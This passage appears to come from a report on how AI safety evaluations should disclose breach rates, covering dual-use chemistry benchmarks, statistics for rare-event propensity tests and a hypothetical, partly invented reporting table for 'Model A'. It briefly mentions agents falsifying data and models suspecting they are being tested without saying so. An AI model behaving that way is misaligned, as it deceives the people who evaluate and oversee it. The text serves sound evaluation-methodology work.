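Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, developed with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered most of the questions even when they recognised the dual use. Whether each answer is a breach depends on how the tester weighs benefit against risk. A single percentage here mostly reflects the tester's threshold, so the report should state the rule for counting a breach and show the rate under a stricter and a looser version.

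Propensity tests look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as an agent falsifying data. Rates close to zero are normal, so these tests need far more trials than most jailbreak tests use. A tester needs about 23,500 independent runs of each of two model versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. At such low rates, the judge's false alarms become the main problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000 will produce as many false flags as there are real cases. With so few flags, people can read all of them, and testers should report whether they did. The International Network also asks testers to report how often the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and warns that a model may suspect this without writing it.

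### Objections to full disclosure

Cost is the most practical of several reasons testers give for publishing less. Running each case five times multiplies the bill for the model and the judge by five, and human labels cost even more. The International Network accepts that outside testers often have small budgets, and it doesn't specify which items they should put first. But most items on the list cost nothing to report, because the tester already has the model version, the settings, the counts and the date. A tester who can't afford extra runs or human labels can state that there was one run and no human check, so that readers can give the result less weight.

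Security is a better reason to withhold details. ISED advises testers to withhold from the public anything in the measures, protocol or test set that could help someone misuse a model, since a full account of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. It suggests giving the public a general description, governments and other trusted bodies more detail, and the developer the full findings. This is sensible for prompts and methods, but the wording is broad enough to excuse leaving out almost anything, and a trial count or an interval gives an attacker very little help. CAISI kept its own tests private and still published the number of attacks it tried.

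Publishing a curve of breach rate against attempts seems to help buyers more than attackers. The curve could show an attacker how long to keep trying, but anyone with access to the model can learn that by trying. A buyer comparing two models has no such easy way to find out.

Lack of space is now a weaker objection, because a paper's main table can fit "0/100 (≤3.0%)" where it had "0%", and the remaining facts can go in a file. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for such files, which helps because leaderboards, system cards and papers now present results in forms that are hard to combine. It also provides software that checks the files and converts existing results, and a shared collection that testers can add to. NIST staff are also drafting templates for public documentation of AI systems more generally, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei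 and Dunietz, 2026).

Authors may also complain that there are already too many checklists. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several for neighbouring fields, including checklists for clinical prediction models and studies of diagnostic accuracy, and a 32-item list for science that uses machine learning. It then adds its own, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test off-the-shelf models, in the hope that the existing guidelines will absorb it and authors in those fields will have one list to follow. The reporting items for breach rates could also be added to existing guidance, since the capability guidance already covers most of them. The missing items are the attempt budget, the attacker's knowledge, the over-refusal rate and an upper limit when no breaches are observed.

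ISED also warns that rigid standards could encourage gaming or discourage new methods. That is a fair argument against prescribing a single test, but a weak one against requiring disclosure, which lets testers run any test they like as long as they describe it.

### A complete statement for Model A

The statement below covers the 0 breaches in 100 trials. Model A is hypothetical, and entries marked with a dagger (†) are invented to show the level of detail.

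| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | 0 breaches in 100 trials; one-sided 95% upper limit (exact binomial) 3.0% |
| What the limit covers | The average chance that one response to a harmful request of this kind is a breach |
| Trial | One response to one request; 100 distinct requests, no retries |
| Cases† | Ten requests from each of ten kinds of harm, drawn at random from 2,000 requests in English; the upper limit for any one kind is 26% |
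| Model† | Version dated 1 September 2026, through the developer's own programming interface; numerical precision not disclosed |
| Surroundings† | No tools; system prompt printed in full; provider's input filter on and output filter off; no further product filters |
| Dates† | 14 and 15 September 2026 |
| Decoding† | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no top-k limit, at most 2,000 tokens, reasoning mode off, a different seed for each request |
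| Judge† | Named model version with its rubric and threshold printed; it caught 45 of 50 known breaches from other models and flagged none of 100 safe responses |
| Limit after judge error† | 3.3% if the judge catches 90% of breaches; 3.7% if it catches 80%, about the lowest share consistent with the check |
| Human labels† | Two people labelled the 150 check responses without seeing the judge's verdicts |
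| Failed runs† | No crashes, empty replies or unusable labels |
| Plan† | The tester fixed the number of trials in advance, ran the test once and would have published any result |
| Over-refusal† | Refused 12 of 100 harmless requests; 95% Wilson interval 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Materials† | Public: labels, code and rubric. For vetted researchers: requests and responses. The tester published a hash of the request file |
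| Interests† | The developer did not pay for the test or see the results before publication |
| Not tested | Jailbreaks, repeated attempts, other languages, agents and real traffic; as many as 78% of cases could still breach within 50 attempts |
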